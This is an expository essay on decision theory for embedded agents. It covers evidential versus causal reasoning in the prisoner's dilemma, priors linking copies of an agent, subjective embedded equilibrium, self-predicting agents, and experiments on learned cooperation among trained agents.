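Suppose Ann and Ben play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one defects). Let q be the probability that Ben makes the same choice as Ann, given her choice. Her expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: }3q,\qquad \text{defect: }q+5(1-q)=5-4q$$

Cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. At q = 0.9, cooperating earns 2.7 points on average and defecting earns 1.4.

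If the choices are independent, Ben cooperates with some probability p whatever Ann does. Ann then expects 3p points from cooperating and 1 + 4p from defecting, so defecting is always better by at least a point. Even if she is nearly sure that Ben will cooperate, with p = 0.95, she expects 2.85 points from cooperating and 4.8 from defecting.

Her better choice therefore depends on how much her forecast of Ben changes with her own action. Suppose she forecasts that he will cooperate with probability c given that she cooperates, and d given that she defects. Cooperating is then better only when 3c exceeds 1 + 4d. If d is one half or more, no value of c is high enough.

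### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist objects that Ann's choice can't affect Ben's, because they choose simultaneously. She gains 2 points by defecting if he cooperates and 1 if he defects. Her cooperation may be evidence that Ben is cooperating, but it doesn't cause him to.

Meulemans and colleagues reply that an intervention comes from outside a system, whereas Ann's deliberation is part of the world she is predicting. If Ben deliberates similarly, treating her own choice as an intervention discards evidence about what he will do and makes her forecasts worse. They accept the causal rule for an agent that is separate from what it models.

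This reply shows that Ann's choice can be evidence about Ben's, which a causal decision theorist can accept. Once Ann has cooperated, she should expect that Ben has too, but the causal theorist would add that she could have earned 5 points instead of 3 by defecting. The remaining disagreement is about what makes a choice rational, which better forecasts can't settle.

The dispute between evidential and causal decision theory matters less to a developer who is about to run two copies of one program against each other. Each copy earns 3 points if the program reasons evidentially and 1 if it reasons causally. A causal decision theorist can also recommend the evidential program, because the developer's choice of program causes what both copies do.

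### What could justify a particular q

The best reason for a high q is knowing where the agents came from. If Ann and Ben run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, q is 1. Meulemans and colleagues also mention weaker sources of similarity, such as AI systems built from the same base model, organisms that share genes, and agents that independently reach the same solution to a problem.

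Sharing a policy isn't enough if the policy randomises. Suppose Ann and Ben both cooperate with the same unknown probability, each using their own random numbers, and Ann considers every value from zero to one equally likely. If she cooperates, her choice is one observation of their shared policy, and the counting rule for Dirichlet distributions gives q = 2/3, just short of 5/7.

When the copies randomise, Ann's choice is strong evidence about Ben's only while she is unsure what policy they share, so the link also weakens as she learns more. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, she expects Ben to cooperate with probability 0.96 if she cooperates and 0.91 if she defects. If only the next round counts, she would expect to earn 4.7 points by defecting and 2.9 by cooperating.

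A record of matching choices can be misleading. Two players who both use tit-for-tat make the same choice in every round, but only because they respond to the same history. Ben would still cooperate in the current round if Ann defected. Ann also can't test whether their choices are linked by tossing a coin to decide what to do. Her choice would then no longer come from reasoning that Ben shares, so it would be an intervention in Ortega and Braun's sense.

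Meulemans and colleagues offer a more general justification using a prior that favours simple universes. A universe whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. If Ann's policy takes 100 bits to describe, a universe that contains both Ann and a copy of her takes only slightly more, while one that contains Ann and an unrelated policy of the same length takes about 200. They take this as a reason to give copies a large prior weight. They also prove that, whichever programming language defines the length, every prior of this kind links agents to their environments, and that some agent-environment pairs are linked arbitrarily strongly.

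But the theorem doesn't determine q. The prior favours a copy over any particular stranger, but there are many possible strangers and their weights add up. The odds depend on how many bits it takes to express "the same policy again" in the language, compared with "another policy". If the first takes five more bits, the prior odds of a copy are roughly 1 to 32, however long the policies are.

### Copies that don't know they are copies

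In repeated play, a small prior weight on copies can grow. Meulemans and colleagues analyse two identical embedded agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each assigns probability α to the other being a copy, and otherwise assumes the other's policy is drawn independently from a set of deterministic policies. Their payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so cooperation looks better to an agent once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

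Suppose α is 0.01, so the odds that the other agent is a copy start at 1 to 99, and suppose an unrelated policy would defect with probability 1/2 in each early round. Both agents start by defecting. A copy is certain to do the same, so each round of mutual defection doubles the odds of a copy. After seven rounds the odds are 128 to 99, and both agents cooperate from the eighth round on.

If many unrelated policies would also defect forever, the agents may never reach this point. If a tenth of those policies would keep defecting for as long as the other player did, mutual defection can raise the odds only tenfold, so the agents defect forever unless α is above 1/11.

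In this example, the agent loses little by mistaking its opponent for a copy. If the opponent is a stranger who always defects, the agent cooperates in the eighth round and gets 0 instead of 1. That one mismatch between their actions permanently rules out the copy hypothesis.

### Subjective embedded equilibrium

Meulemans and colleagues define an equilibrium to describe where such agents end up. An ε-subjective embedded equilibrium consists of a policy and a set of beliefs for each agent, with two properties:

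- Each policy is an embedded best response to that agent's own beliefs.
- Each agent's probability for any future event is within ε of the true one.

They prove convergence for infinitely repeated games in which every agent sees all the actions and knows its own payoffs. Each agent must play an exact embedded best response, and its beliefs must have a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth. Here, a grain of truth means that the agent gives positive weight to the actual universe, including its own behaviour. Then for every ε there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the rest of the game is an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. If the agents' priors don't link their own policies to the others', the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's convergence to Nash equilibrium.

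Mutual cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma can be an equilibrium of this kind, though never a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Ann gives probability 1 − δ to mutual cooperation and δ to mutual defection. However small δ is, she is certain that Ben will defect if she does, so cooperating is her best response. But she could instead give probability δ to the case where she defects and Ben cooperates. As δ shrinks to zero, both sets of beliefs approach the same correct prediction, that both players will cooperate, but under the second set she should defect. If neither player ever defects, they never find out which beliefs are right.

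The paper's objective version, the embedded equilibrium, replaces these private beliefs with a given rule for how the others' policies would change if one agent's did. A developer could create such a rule by making all the agents share parameters. Play in repeated games comes close to such an equilibrium if all the agents also have identical beliefs about the universe.

The guarantees are much weaker when agents must also learn what earns rewards. Any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs, and the same is true of the ordinary subjective version of Nash equilibrium. This is because agents can hold the kind of dogmatic prior that kept a Bayes-optimal agent from exploring in matching pennies. Embedded agents can also get stuck by treating their own deviation as evidence that they live in a universe with low rewards.

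### Agents that forecast their own actions

Because ρ predicts the agent's own behaviour, the agent doesn't need to plan far ahead. For each action it could take now, it uses ρ to predict everything that would follow, including its own later choices, and then picks the action with the highest expected reward. As it observes itself choosing better actions this way, it learns to expect more such choices.

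Catt and colleagues introduced this idea in 2023 with the Self-AIXI agent, which keeps separate beliefs about its own policy and its environment. They left open whether the agent's beliefs could include the policy it actually follows. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

Consistent beliefs don't guarantee good decisions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead can permanently fall short of the best response to its own beliefs, for at least one computable environment and choice of programming language. Letting the number of steps grow without limit avoids the problem.

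All of these results about embedded agents are theoretical. The paper reports no experiments, and its universal agents can't run on any computer.

### Experiments with trained agents

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, from the same Google group in 2026, tests a practical approximation. Its main agent is the one described earlier, which simulates future rounds with a neural network. The network also forecasts the agent's own next action, and the agent adjusts this forecast towards actions that earn more in the simulations:

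$$\pi(a\mid h)\;\propto\;p(a\mid h)\,e^{\beta Q(h,a)}$$

where p is the network's forecast, Q is the average simulated reward and β sets the strength of the adjustment. After each batch of matches, the researchers retrain the network on all the play so far. The network learns ordinary conditional probabilities, so it could pick up a link between the agent's own choice and its partner's.

The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against simple opponents that remembered only the last round and cooperated with randomly chosen probabilities. The agents were not told whom they were facing, so they had to infer it from the match so far, without any change to the network (in-context inference). The learning agents came to cooperate with one another, and so did agents trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning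 method.

Both kinds of agent ended up defecting when the researchers removed the simple opponents. They also defected when the researchers identified the opponent at the start of each match, by revealing a simple opponent's policy or marking the opponent as another learner.

The researchers attribute the cooperation to extortion, and they tested this explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only against simple opponents, and it learned to identify its opponent and adapt during a match. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by steering it into cooperating on terms that gave the new agent the larger share of the points. When two of these extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. With A2C this last stage was unstable, and some pairs later went back to defecting.

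These results give little support to the idea that the agents cooperated because they treated their own choices as evidence about their partners. A2C has no model that predicts the partner's actions, yet its agents also learned to cooperate. Marking the opponent as another learner should have made it easier to reason from similarity, but the agents defected. And in a match of 100 rounds, cooperating can increase an agent's own reward by influencing the partner's later moves. A single round between copies of one agent, with no earlier play to respond to, would remove that incentive.
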